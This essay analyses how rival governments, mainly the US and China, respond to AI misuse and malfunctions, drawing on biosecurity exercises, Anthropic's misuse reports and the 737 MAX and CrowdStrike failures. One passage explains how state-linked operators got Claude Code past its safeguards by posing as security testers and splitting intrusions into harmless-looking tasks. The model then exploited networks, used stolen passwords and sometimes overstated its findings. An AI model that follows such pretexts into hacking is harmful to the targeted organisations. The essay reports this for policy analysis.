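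Military competition also continued. On 13 December 2001, Bush gave Russia six months' notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the 1972 agreement Moscow had been trying to save. Putin called the decision a mistake but kept cooperating against terrorism. Glaser's *Face to Face in Shanghai*, which reviews US relations with China in the last quarter of 2001, describes a better atmosphere but continuing friction over missile defence, weapons exports, human rights and Taiwan. An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Counterterrorism Cooperation* (2006) described that cooperation as limited.

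Governments also used the common cause against their own opponents. In the speech offering Washington his help, Putin also gave the Chechen rebels 72 hours to cut their ties with international terrorists and begin talks on disarming. The Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Gives Chechen Rebels Three Days to Lay Down Their Arms* reported that the rebels' leader, Aslan Maskhadov, accused Putin of exploiting the American tragedy. American officials kept urging a political settlement, according to *Washington Continues to Call for Negotiations to End Chechen War* (Abbas, 2001). In 2002, however, the United States designated the East Turkistan Islamic Movement, a Uighur group that Beijing had long denounced, as a terrorist organisation.

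UN Security Council Resolution 1373, adopted after the attacks of 2001, did not define terrorism, so each government could apply the word to its own enemies. Governments could stretch "misuse of AI" in the same way. Two of them might sign a text on keeping powerful models from "malicious actors" when one means people who want to make a virus and the other also means political dissidents.

After hijackers used airliners as weapons in 2001, the United States closed its airspace for about two days and then let airliners fly again. Governments required stronger cockpit doors, searched passengers more thoroughly and drew up no-fly lists. Nobody influential proposed to stop building large aircraft, because the danger came from who was flying them and they were too useful to give up.

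After smallpox was eradicated, the only acknowledged stocks of the virus were in one American and one Russian laboratory. The United States had planned to destroy its stock, but in November 2001 the Bush administration decided to keep it so that scientists could develop vaccines and drugs in case terrorists had the virus too. AI companies could make much the same argument for building a more capable model after a terrorist attack.

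### A virus that escapes before anyone uses it

RAND's Viral Uplift exercises presented Americans with a biological version of this problem. Shenk and colleagues ran the scenario ten times with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject specialists. In the scenario, someone has used AI to generate a virus, which escapes by accident and causes a global pandemic while several states and non-state groups race to acquire similar weapons.

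The release of the virus is accidental, but the disaster is still misuse because the AI did what its user wanted. Governments would find it harder to cooperate than after the attacks of 2001, because they would have to worry about terrorists and each other at once. A state that says it needs the virus for vaccine research may be telling the truth or hiding a weapons programme.

Participants disagreed about whether AI is a "force multiplier" for biological threats or a "game changer", and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people and groups likely to misuse them. The answer to the first question affects the answer to the second. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose one person in a million would release a deadly virus if able to. If AI helps only the 10,000 people who nearly have the skills already, the expected number of attackers is 0.01, and the police can monitor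 such a small profession. If AI makes the task possible for 100 million people, the expected number is 100, and police who stop 95 of them still miss five. Officials who see AI as a force multiplier will therefore want to pursue suspects, while those who see it as a game changer will want to restrict the models.

Participants also disagreed about when a biological threat would justify escalation and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They also wanted more intelligence and counterintelligence, and monitoring of who was acquiring the technology. RAND's summary lists no judgement about working with China and does not name the states in the race, so the exercises provide little evidence about whether Americans would see such a pandemic as a danger shared with Beijing.

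According to a secondhand account, ThinkTankWeekly's digest of *Infinite Potential* (2026), the exercises indicated that containing advanced AI capabilities was probably infeasible, and participants favoured resilience through medical countermeasures and detection. If the digest is right, many participants doubted that even access controls would hold. They chose instead to prepare for an attack, which a government can do without a rival's cooperation.

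### Fourteen people in Munich

An exercise at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 included Chinese experts. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, organised it with the conference, and *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes it. The exercise had fourteen participants and two chairs, the former American energy secretary Ernest Moniz and the German diplomat Wolfgang Ischinger.

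Most of the fourteen worked for American universities, companies or research organisations. Two worked for Chinese institutions: Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's CISS, and Brian Tse, founder of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing. The others included the colonel who directs the German army's microbiology institute, and Jane Halton, an Australian who chairs a coalition that funds epidemic vaccines. Several had held high office, but none represented the American or Chinese government.

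The scenario takes place in the invented country of Ankovia. In July 2026 an unusual virus appears in several of its cities at once. It resembles a virus that usually gives children a mild respiratory illness, but it invades the nervous system and causes paralysis and respiratory failure in a tenth of cases. By 12 August there are more than 360,000 cases, and investigators have identified the culprit as KILL-9, an apocalyptic Ankovian group whose members include trained virologists. KILL-9 posed as a biotechnology start-up to buy materials and engineered the virus with biological design tools, which are AI systems trained on biological data. A year later, 60 million people have died.

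In the last stage the participants became an international commission of inquiry and weighed six ways of preventing a repeat.

| Measure | How the participants judged it |
|---|---|
| Managed access (users must prove who they are and why they need a tool) | The most promising: moderately to highly effective, feasible, unlikely to hold back science |
| Incentives such as grants and tax relief | Supported, especially within individual countries |
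| Screening built into the tools | Useful in principle, but the technology was immature |
| Codes of conduct | Easy to adopt, doubtful against determined attackers |
| Punitive measures, national or international | Sharply divided |
| Controls on training data | The least popular: most wanted to reject it or explore it only in very limited contexts |

None of the participants supported waiting to see what happened. They agreed that an international forum should assess the risks, but had little interest in a new treaty regime. They thought existing instruments, including UN Security Council Resolution 1540 and the Biological Weapons Convention, were poorly suited to a technology that changes so fast.

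Chinese and American experts took part in this discussion and broadly agreed that the danger was real, which is encouraging. But the scenario left out the hardest questions, because Ankovia is nobody's rival, KILL-9 has no state sponsor, and investigators find the proof in its compound within weeks. The organisers also chose the six measures and did not include a halt to building more capable tools. The participants' preference for managed access over the other modest measures therefore doesn't show whether they would have preferred it to a halt.

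One idea came closer to a limit on development. The participants thought the forum could discuss red lines, meaning capability levels, set in advance, that would trigger immediate intervention. How close this comes to a limit depends on the intervention, which could mean stricter checks on customers or not building the next model.

### Why access controls are the likely answer

Terrorist misuse looks like the AI danger that rival governments could most easily treat as a shared concern, partly because they can condemn a terrorist without admitting a fault in their own companies. CISS sees a common interest in keeping biological weapons from small groups, and Tech Policy Press says the same of chemical weapons.

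Misuse is nevertheless a weak argument for a halt. If the problem is the person using the model, a government can try to remove that person and keep the model. Its own scientists, soldiers and companies will still want the most capable AI they can get. A rival that reads the disaster the same way will reach the same conclusion.

Official talks have followed this pattern so far, even without a mass-casualty attack. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown weaknesses in widely used software, and officials feared what criminals or terrorists might do with it. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that at the Beijing summit in May, the United States and China planned a protocol of best practices to keep such people from exploiting the strongest models. It also quoted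 an interview in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead. He wanted as much innovation as safety would allow, and doubted that the talks would be happening if China were ahead. By November the dialogue covered model testing and serious incidents but, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), included no commitment to slow development.

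The emphasis on non-state actors came from Bessent. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) notes that China's announcement of the dialogue gave no details of its scope. But it also reports that Xiao Qian, who had been at the Munich exercise, counted the spread of cyber and biological attack capabilities to non-state actors among the most pressing cross-border risks. She called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and preferred narrow work where interests clearly overlap.

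Access controls can still set rivals against each other, because someone has to decide who gets access. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations so they could repair their systems. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that none of these organisations was Chinese, and that Anthropic refused a request from a Chinese think tank. In June the American government restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a version with more safeguards. It later lifted the controls on Fable but continued to limit the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

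Washington had reasons for this restriction, since attackers could use the same weaknesses that defenders wanted to repair. But it also shut out Chinese banks that needed to defend themselves against criminals. Officials in Beijing could fully agree about the danger from terrorists and still see the restriction as a way of keeping China behind. Resolution 1373 didn't have this problem, because governments could freeze terrorists' money without withholding banking from China.

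### When denying access means not building

The best counterargument is that access controls may not work on AI. A nuclear weapon needs scarce material that guards can count, but an AI model is a file, and nobody can get it back once a thief has copied it or a developer has published it. If access controls don't work, governments that are serious about denying a capability to terrorists would have to limit its creation.

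The risk then grows with the number of developers. Suppose ten companies each hold a model that could help a terrorist make a pandemic virus, and each has a 5% chance per year of losing control of it through theft or a failure of its safeguards. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one within five years is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If only three companies hold such models, the chance falls to 54%. Given these figures, a government might reasonably decide that fewer companies should build such models, or that none should for now.

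But on these numbers, better security helps just as much. If all ten companies cut their yearly risk from 5% to 1%, the five-year risk is about 40%, which is lower than with three companies at 5%. The reply therefore depends on how good security can get. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes the safeguards on the most advanced American models as mostly voluntary, so companies probably still have room to improve them. As long as they do, officials who dislike the idea of a halt can propose better security instead.

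Limits on building can also stop short of a halt. For example, a developer could leave dangerous biological data out of a model's training. The participants in Munich mostly disliked that idea, partly because so much of the data is already public, but opinion may have shifted. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that a RAND study published in August 2026 recommended protecting biological datasets as well as tools. RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* describes a 2025 workshop, held by RAND and NTI in Paris, where participants favoured "if–then" thresholds, which require a developer to take certain precautions if tests show that its model has a certain dangerous ability. Such a threshold could lead to a halt if no available precaution were good enough.

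MacCarthy and Schonander quote the former American official Chris McGuire, who hopes the talks between the two governments will lead to safety agreements that constrain China's development of AI and, to a lesser extent, American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander think this asks too much of governments that trust each other so little, and would limit the talks to sharing technical practices.

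The reply has some historical support. In 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced American biological weapons, partly to avoid spreading them. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had argued that the programme was pioneering a cheap technology that others could easily copy and use against the United States. But the United States could rely on nuclear weapons instead, and nothing comparable could replace advanced AI. A government considering a halt to AI training after a terrorist attack would also know that the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme.

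### When the attacker used the rival's open-weight model

In the cases so far, the attacker's tool was not tied to any particular rival. Suppose instead that a terrorist group kills thousands of Americans with a virus, and investigators find on its computers an open-weight model from a Chinese company, altered so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. American officials could then blame a foreign company as well as the terrorists. They could say that China gave the world a weapon, and demand that it stop publishing its models.

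This would be the rival's-lapse reading, and it might be correct. The company might have skipped tests for biological risk that its competitors carried out. But the terrorists' use of a Chinese model would not show that they needed one. To find out, American laboratories would have to remove the safeguards from comparable American open-weight models in the same way and give them the same requests. If an American model helped just as much, the problem would be the practice of publishing such capable models, and the terrorists would have chosen the Chinese one for convenience. If only the Chinese model helped, the blame would be better founded. Chinese laboratories could check either result using the same model files.

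Agreeing on what to do would be harder. MacCarthy and Schonander observe that almost all of China's models are open-weight (they say "open source") and that Chinese developers use this openness to embed their models in infrastructure at home and abroad. They expect Beijing to see any pressure to restrict these models as a disguised attempt to hold back its industry. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted in *China-US launch AI dialogue*, has already warned against using AI security as a catch-all reason to treat open-source models as a security matter.

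Washington would also have to explain its own policy. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the American government encouraged open models and said they had "geostrategic value", and it places no restrictions on publishing them. Chinese officials could reply that America had also wanted to lead in open models. If the attack had killed people in Shanghai and the model had been American, each government might well make the other's argument.

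The two governments could still agree to test open-weight models for biological risk before release and withhold any that failed. This rule would bind developers in both countries, though it would probably affect China more, because more of its industry depends on releasing open-weight models. But it would restrict only publication, so companies could still train more capable models and sell access to them from their own servers.

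## Cyber misuse when the rival state is a suspect

Rival governments can jointly condemn a terrorist who used an AI model, whoever built it. Hacking is harder for them to discuss because each government often suspects the other first. Between November 2025 and November 2026, American, British and Chinese officials and companies issued several public accusations and warnings about AI-assisted hacking.

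### What Anthropic alleged in November 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed someone using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. Two months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it labelled GTG-1002. The group had targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins, though CyberScoop reported that the company had claimed at least 30.

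The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless. Claude searched the networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried out stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the human part then took two to ten minutes. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. Because it otherwise did what its users wanted, this was misuse, even though people did little of the work.

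Anthropic published much less about who the users were. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) noted that the company claimed "high confidence" but did not explain how it had identified the hackers or name the targets. Toby Murray, in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025), noted that the report also lacked indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as the attackers' tools and the computers they worked from, that let other victims recognise the same campaign. Anthropic did describe features expected of a state operation, including ample resources, targets of intelligence value and signs that the hackers passed their access to other teams, but it did not say whether it blamed Beijing because of them.

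The company may have given the authorities better evidence in private, and it had a good reason to keep its detection methods secret. But an official in Beijing who didn't know whether a Chinese agency was responsible could have learned little from the public report beyond the fact that an American company believed one was.

### How each government answered

The day after the report, a Bloomberg journalist asked Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, about it. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025), Lin said he was not familiar with the specifics but called the accusation groundless. He said that China opposes hacking and rejects "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity", but he did not mention AI.

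Lin had answered earlier accusations, which did not involve AI, in much the same way. Global Times' *China refutes US intelligence accusations of hacking* (2024) reports his reply when American officials accused China of breaching several telecommunications companies. After the United States indicted twelve Chinese nationals in March 2025 over a series of hacking attacks, Lin again rejected the charge, this time adding that American intelligence had attacked two Chinese high-tech companies, according to Xinhua's *China rejects US groundless accusations on cyberattack* (2025). The ministry apparently saw Anthropic's report as one more hacking charge.

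American lawmakers treated the attack as a hostile act. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic, Google and Quantum Xchange to testify, citing Anthropic's finding that a group backed by China was responsible. Logan Graham of Anthropic appeared at the hearing on 17 December. Senators Hassan, a Democrat, and Ernst, a Republican, wrote to the White House's national cyber director about an "emerging national security threat".

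Both sides could instead have taken up Anthropic's statement in the report that other leading models would probably behave as Claude had. Chinese laboratories could have checked this by telling their own models the same story about testing defences. The result would have been useful whoever GTG-1002 was, because if the trick worked, criminals could use it against Chinese banks. Some laboratories may well have run such tests without publishing them, but Lin's answer gave no hint of it.

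American officials have also changed the subject when accused of hacking, as the Chinese ministry often does. In October 2025 China accused the US National Security Agency of hacking its National Time Service Center. The Associated Press (2025) reported that the American embassy did not address the allegation and instead described Chinese cyberattacks as the most active and persistent threat to American government and business.

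In its account, Anthropic asked why a company should keep building models that hackers can misuse in this way, and answered that defenders need the same abilities, rather than concluding that development should halt.

### Two undergraduates in Hunan

Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) described a group, GTG-10007, that was much harder to classify. The report covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The group's operators spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province. Anthropic identified two of them as undergraduates studying computing at a university in the province. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another.

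The group targeted about fifty organisations, including government agencies in several parts of the world. It had Claude take apart security products around the clock to find flaws unknown to their makers, and one line of this work produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Thirteen AI agents collected public material on a schedule, some of it from American military websites. Anthropic judged that part of this collection matched the priorities of state intelligence.

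But Anthropic says the operators concentrated their hands-on intrusions "exclusively on domestic China victims". (The report also mentions citizen records taken from a Southeast Asian government agency, and does not explain how that fits with this claim.) The students might have been working for the state, hoping to sell to it, or building a portfolio for job interviews. Anthropic called the operation espionage but did not call the group state-sponsored, a label it gave GTG-1002.

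Investigators used to suspect a state when an attack was skilful and large, because few others could manage one. In the report, Anthropic says that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. The method it had seen in the suspected state campaign of 2025 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including criminals and a lone French-speaking activist.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an investigator starts with a 25% suspicion that a state is responsible, or odds of 1 to 3. If 90% of state campaigns look expert and only 5% of private ones do, a state campaign is 18 times as likely to look expert as a private one. Seeing an expert-looking attack then raises the odds to 6 to 1, or 86%. If AI raises the private figure to 60%, the ratio falls to 1.5, and the same evidence raises the probability only to 33%.

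In several of the cases, hackers ran their attacks with AI access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity appeared to come from those customers. A Chinese company that traced an attack to an American firm's Claude account might conclude that the firm was attacking it, even though a criminal in a third country had stolen the key and carried out the attack.

### A common problem that nobody took up

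The Hunan group's case looks like a good opportunity for cooperation. Chinese organisations had suffered the hands-on break-ins, and an American company had evidence about who carried them out. Chinese police could have asked for that evidence, and American officials could have offered it as a small test of whether the two governments can work together on crime.

There is no public sign that either did so. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", but does not say which countries' authorities. The Reuters story *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (Vicens and Baptista, 2026) led with attempts to develop biological weapons and a suspected Russian campaign against Ukraine, followed by the charge that Chinese competitors had tried to extract Claude's capabilities. Beijing's most prominent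 reply to Anthropic that week was to its chief executive's call for the United States to restrain Chinese AI (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). Chinese officials would find it hard to accept help from a company whose head was asking Washington to hold their industry back.

American officials also had reasons for caution. If the students did work for Chinese intelligence, handing over the evidence would show their employers how Anthropic had caught them. Washington also often suspects that the Chinese state is behind the actions of private companies and individuals. Two days before Anthropic's report, three American security agencies accused private Chinese AI companies of extracting capabilities from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to an Associated Press story carried by La Nación (2026). This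 suspicion fits Jervis's observation that officials see a rival as more centralised than it is, although the officials are sometimes right.

So a non-state attacker doesn't guarantee that rival governments will interpret an attack the same way, as they did after the attacks of 2001. When two computing students collect American military documents, each government can plausibly suspect the other of hidden motives.

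### Chen Yixin's six risks

On 13 September 2026, three days after Anthropic's report, Chen Yixin published a signed article on AI in *China Cyberspace*, the journal of China's internet regulator. Chen heads the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency. In David Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen opens by calling AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers". The article makes innovation the main driving force and security the baseline requirement. This policy of developing AI quickly and safely leaves little room for a halt.

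Chen then lists six risks. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) and *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (China Daily, 2026) both describe them.

| Risk | Chen's concern | Whom he blames |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Cheap, mass-produced rumours and harmful content | "Hostile forces" |
| Cybersecurity | Faster discovery of software flaws and faster writing of malware | "Some countries and organizations" |
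| Espionage and data leaks | AI tools that gather secrets; Chinese users who put sensitive data into foreign products | Foreign intelligence agencies and careless users |
| Technology | Export controls, closed-source systems and monopolies | Countries that restrict access |
| Social governance | AI developing faster than laws and ethical standards | Nobody in particular |
| Military affairs | Algorithms that help decide how accurate strikes are | Nobody in particular |

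Four of the six risks involve a human adversary or a foreign government. Washington could share Chen's worry about the speed of AI development, but it is a suspect in the espionage risk and the main target of the complaint about technology. It would also find it hard to share Chen's concern about the first risk, because "harmful information" could include criticism of the Communist Party that American law protects.

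On cybersecurity, Chen names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that AI has made it much easier to find flaws and turn them into weapons. He sees a serious risk to China's critical information infrastructure. He does not claim that anyone has used either model against China, and Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, notes that Chen gives no example of any attack. Chen also does not mention China's own hacking.

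His fear is therefore about what the models can do and who controls them. The players in RAND's Cyber Surprise exercises had faced the same kind of problem from the American side when they learned of a new Chinese capability. He mostly proposes what a worried rival would choose: stronger security reviews, a national platform to monitor AI risks, and more research on chips and software. Some of these measures would also place new burdens on Chinese developers, which is one sign that he sees the danger as shared, although a country that expected an American attack would want them too.

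China Daily's English account of the article includes the warning about "some countries and organizations" but leaves out both model names. The editors may have been saving space, or they may have wanted to avoid a quarrel shortly before the Washington summit. A foreign diplomat who read only the English version would have thought Chen's warning less pointed than it was.

Other Chinese officials put more weight on failures of the technology itself. Guangming Online (2026) reported that on 1 September Wang Lihong of the internet regulator had listed five risks, including AI systems' built-in fragility and the danger of extreme loss of control. A day after Chen's article, the regulator named loss of control as a core risk in its new AI safety framework. Neither Martin nor China Daily mentions loss of control among Chen's six. The two officials may read the same incident differently, because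 a spy chief's job is to look for enemies, while a regulator has to deal with products that fail. Yet even Wang's list ended by accusing certain countries of publishing false test reports on AI models to smear other countries' technology. An official who believes that will not trust a British or American laboratory to say what is wrong with a Chinese model.

### Britain's forecast and Mao Ning's reply

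In early November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, issued a warning about China. A journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry about it on 4 November. According to the journalist's question, as reported in Global Times' *China expresses 'serious concern' over UK's unfounded 'cyber challenge' claims* (2026), the centre thought China "highly likely" to use AI frequently in hacking operations by 2028.

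Like Chen's warning, Britain's claim was a forecast and did not concern a particular break-in, so no log file could have settled the matter. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, called it an attempt to suppress China's AI development under the old pretext of cyberattacks. Global Times summarised the reply as an objection to speculative language that smeared China without evidence. Mao also said that AI-related cyber risk is a challenge for all countries and that they should write new rules together at the United Nations.

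These two positions are consistent. If AI-assisted hackers endanger everyone, any country could be a victim, but it doesn't follow that any particular country is an attacker. British officials could also accept Mao's general statement without withdrawing anything they have said about China.

The general statement even supports the denial. If AI hacking threatens all countries equally, singling out China looks unfair, and perhaps like an excuse to hold back a competitor. Mao said the British accusation would damage the UK's credibility in cooperation on AI safety. A government can deflect blame by talking about shared danger, whether or not it believes the danger is shared.

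With misuse, then, "it could happen to us" can mean that a country could be the victim or that it could be the source. A government may accept that foreign hackers could use AI against its power stations, yet refuse to consider that its own agencies or students are doing the same to others. Admitting the second might oblige it to arrest people, restrict its own spies or make its AI companies check their customers, while admitting the first requires very little.

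### What a routine denial is worth

Foreign ministries' replies to hacking accusations are usually weak evidence because they vary so little with the facts, but an unusual reply can be much more informative. Suppose a ministry denies 98% of true accusations and 99.9% of false ones. An observer who thought an accusation 50% likely to be true should lower that estimate to about 49.5% after a denial. If the ministry does not deny the accusation, the observer should raise the estimate to about 95%, because the ministry is twenty times as likely to withhold a denial when the accusation is true.

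The same goes for phrases about common challenges. Mao's September reply to the American agencies' charges against Chinese AI companies, reported in Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), also combined a rejection with a call for cooperation. A phrase that officials use after every accusation isn't evidence that the latest incident has changed their minds. It may still be sincere, and diplomats can use it. A British negotiator, for example, could quote Mao's words and ask which rules China would accept for its own developers.

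A surprising act would be more informative. If Chinese prosecutors had charged the Hunan group, or if Beijing had asked Anthropic for the records, observers would have learned that China was willing to treat at least some Chinese users of AI as a shared problem. If Washington had offered those records first, observers would have learned as much about Washington.

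## A faulty deployed system: the Boeing 737 MAX and the CrowdStrike outage

Governments argue about who carried out a cyberattack, but after a malfunction they usually know within days whose product failed and argue instead about how far the fault extends. Two failures of American software show how foreign governments have dealt with that question. The Boeing 737 MAX failure caused two airliner crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The CrowdStrike failure stopped millions of computers in July 2024. In both cases software acted automatically before the people relying on it understood what was wrong, though neither fault was in a trained AI model.

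### How one sensor brought down an airliner

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, which made it less stable in some situations. To compensate, the company added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains that MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS pushed it down, and could do so again after the pilots had pulled it back up.

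This happened on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta on 28 October 2018. A third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the control MCAS was moving, and they landed safely. The captain's log entry did not mention the switches. The next day the same aircraft took off with a new crew, who counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another false sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after takeoff and killed 157.

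Between the two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the MAX, let it keep flying while Boeing worked on changes to MCAS. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, say FAA officials were still calling the Lion Air crash a "one-off" in February 2019. The officials accepted that MCAS needed fixing but seemed convinced that the fix would be easy and that the pilots deserved most of the blame. If a medical AI sold abroad harmed patients, the seller's government might likewise begin by blaming foreign nurses.

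### Three days in March 2019

China was the first country to ground the aircraft, the day after the Ethiopian crash. Its regulator, the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC), pointed out that both crashed planes were newly delivered and had crashed during takeoff, according to DW's *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes* (2019). The CAAC also cited its principle of "zero tolerance" for safety hazards. Indonesia followed about nine hours later.

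On the same day, the FAA told other regulators that the MAX could keep flying because it had no data that justified action. Few of them waited for such data, and by the end of 12 March Singapore, Australia, Britain, India and the European Union had all suspended MAX flights. The Los Angeles Times' *Across the globe, a question of air safety* (2019) reports that European officials were partly responding to new satellite information, which suggested that the two flights had behaved alike. Canada cited similar evidence when it changed its mind on 13 March.

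The United States grounded the MAX a few hours after Canada did. The FAA's acting head said wreckage showed how the aircraft was configured just after takeoff, and that this raised "the possibility of a shared cause", according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019).

On 11 March the Chinese and American regulators had much the same facts, but China grounded the aircraft until someone could show that it was safe, while the FAA let it keep flying unless someone could show a danger. China's rule looks better in hindsight. After the Lion Air crash, an internal FAA analysis had estimated that the flaw, if left unfixed, could cause about fifteen more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA's head of aviation safety told the House committee's staff that he had not known of this analysis.

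The delay also damaged trust in the American regulator. When batteries in Boeing's 787 caught fire in 2013, foreign authorities largely followed the FAA. This time, the Los Angeles Times noted, Ethiopia sent the flight recorders to France instead of the United States. A government that doubts a rival's account of an AI malfunction might also want a third country to examine the logs.

### Safety judgement or trade signal?

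There were reasons to suspect China's motives. It was in a trade war with the United States, and three months earlier Canada had arrested the chief financial officer of the Chinese company Huawei at the request of the US. China was also developing the C919, a competitor to the MAX. Chad Ohlandt, a RAND engineer quoted by the Los Angeles Times, said China wanted others to consider its regulator "a similar gold standard" to the FAA. In Zhou and Lu's *China's 'zero tolerance' attitude means grounding troubled Boeing 737 Max 8*, the security director of a Shanghai airline argued that China, as the largest market for aircraft and now a manufacturer, should have its own say on safety.

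The evidence for a real safety judgement is stronger, at least for the grounding. Li Jian, the CAAC's deputy head, said the FAA and Boeing had not satisfactorily answered its questions about the software after the first crash. "They have had difficulty making a decision, so we took the lead," he told reporters. He denied that the trade dispute had played a part. The CAAC had met the FAA and Boeing to discuss the proposed repair on 7 March, three days before the second crash, according to Yicai Global, a Chinese business news service. Eight Chinese citizens died in that crash, in Ethiopia. The CAAC also had a record of strictness to protect. The Air Current's *China's aviation regulator orders grounding of 737 Max* cites industry figures showing that North Asia, including China, had lost no jets in accidents since 2012.

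The best evidence that China grounded the 737 MAX for safety reasons is that dozens of other governments, including close American allies, grounded it within two days. China also kept flying its older Boeing jets, which it might not have done if it mainly wanted to punish Boeing. But its roughly 96 MAX aircraft were only about 3% of the national fleet, so grounding them cost China little, whatever its motive.

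China's delay in letting the MAX fly again is harder to interpret. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020, after 20 months. In December 2019 the CAAC had said that before the MAX could return it wanted a new certification of the design, effective pilot training, and an investigation of both crashes followed by measures to prevent another, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China has 'important concerns' about Boeing 737 MAX design changes* (2019). In March 2021 the CAAC's deputy head still had major safety concerns, Caixin Global (2021) reported. In June The Japan Times (2021) attributed the delay partly to regulatory hurdles and partly to trade tensions and Western efforts to counter Chinese competition. An analyst quoted in Freed and Lampert's *As regulators prepare to weigh in on 737 MAX, FAA's global dominance* had worried that Beijing might use the aircraft as "a tool" in its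 dispute with Washington.

The CAAC accepted the design changes in December 2021, and a Chinese airline carried passengers on a MAX again in January 2023, 46 months after the grounding. Some of the delay was probably ordinary caution. India cleared the aircraft only in August 2021 and Singapore only in September, though neither was in a trade war with the United States. The Air Current calls the Chinese regulator "notoriously slow and cautious". The thirteen months between China's technical approval and the first passenger flight are harder to attribute to safety concerns, but pandemic restrictions had also left Chinese airlines with little need for more aircraft.

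China's motive therefore seems to have been mainly safety in March 2019, and a mixture of safety and trade later. Motives could shift in the same way after an AI malfunction. A government might ban a rival's medical software for good safety reasons, then find that the ban also protects its own companies and gives it leverage in negotiations. If the ban continued after the software was fixed, the rival's officials might conclude that it had been political from the start.

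### A 21st field of data

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program called Falcon that watches computers for signs of an attack. Falcon runs deep inside the Windows operating system, so an error in it can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024 the company sent a routine update to help Falcon detect new attack techniques. Four earlier updates of this kind had worked, but according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024), this one supplied 21 fields of data when Falcon expected 20. The mismatch made Falcon read memory outside the permitted area, and Windows crashed.

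Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The damage was disproportionate because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Airlines cancelled flights, and banks and hospitals lost systems they needed. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of Falcon installations on Windows were back online by 29 July.

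China largely escaped the CrowdStrike outage. Feng's *CrowdStrike-Microsoft outage* reports that QAX, a Chinese security company, put the number of affected machines there in the "tens of thousands", mostly at the local offices of foreign firms. The BBC's *How China swerved worst of global tech meltdown* explains that hardly anyone in China used CrowdStrike, partly because few organisations there will buy software from an American firm that has warned publicly about Chinese hacking. Some people on Chinese social media did complain that they couldn't check into a Sheraton or a Marriott.

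### What China concluded about foreign software

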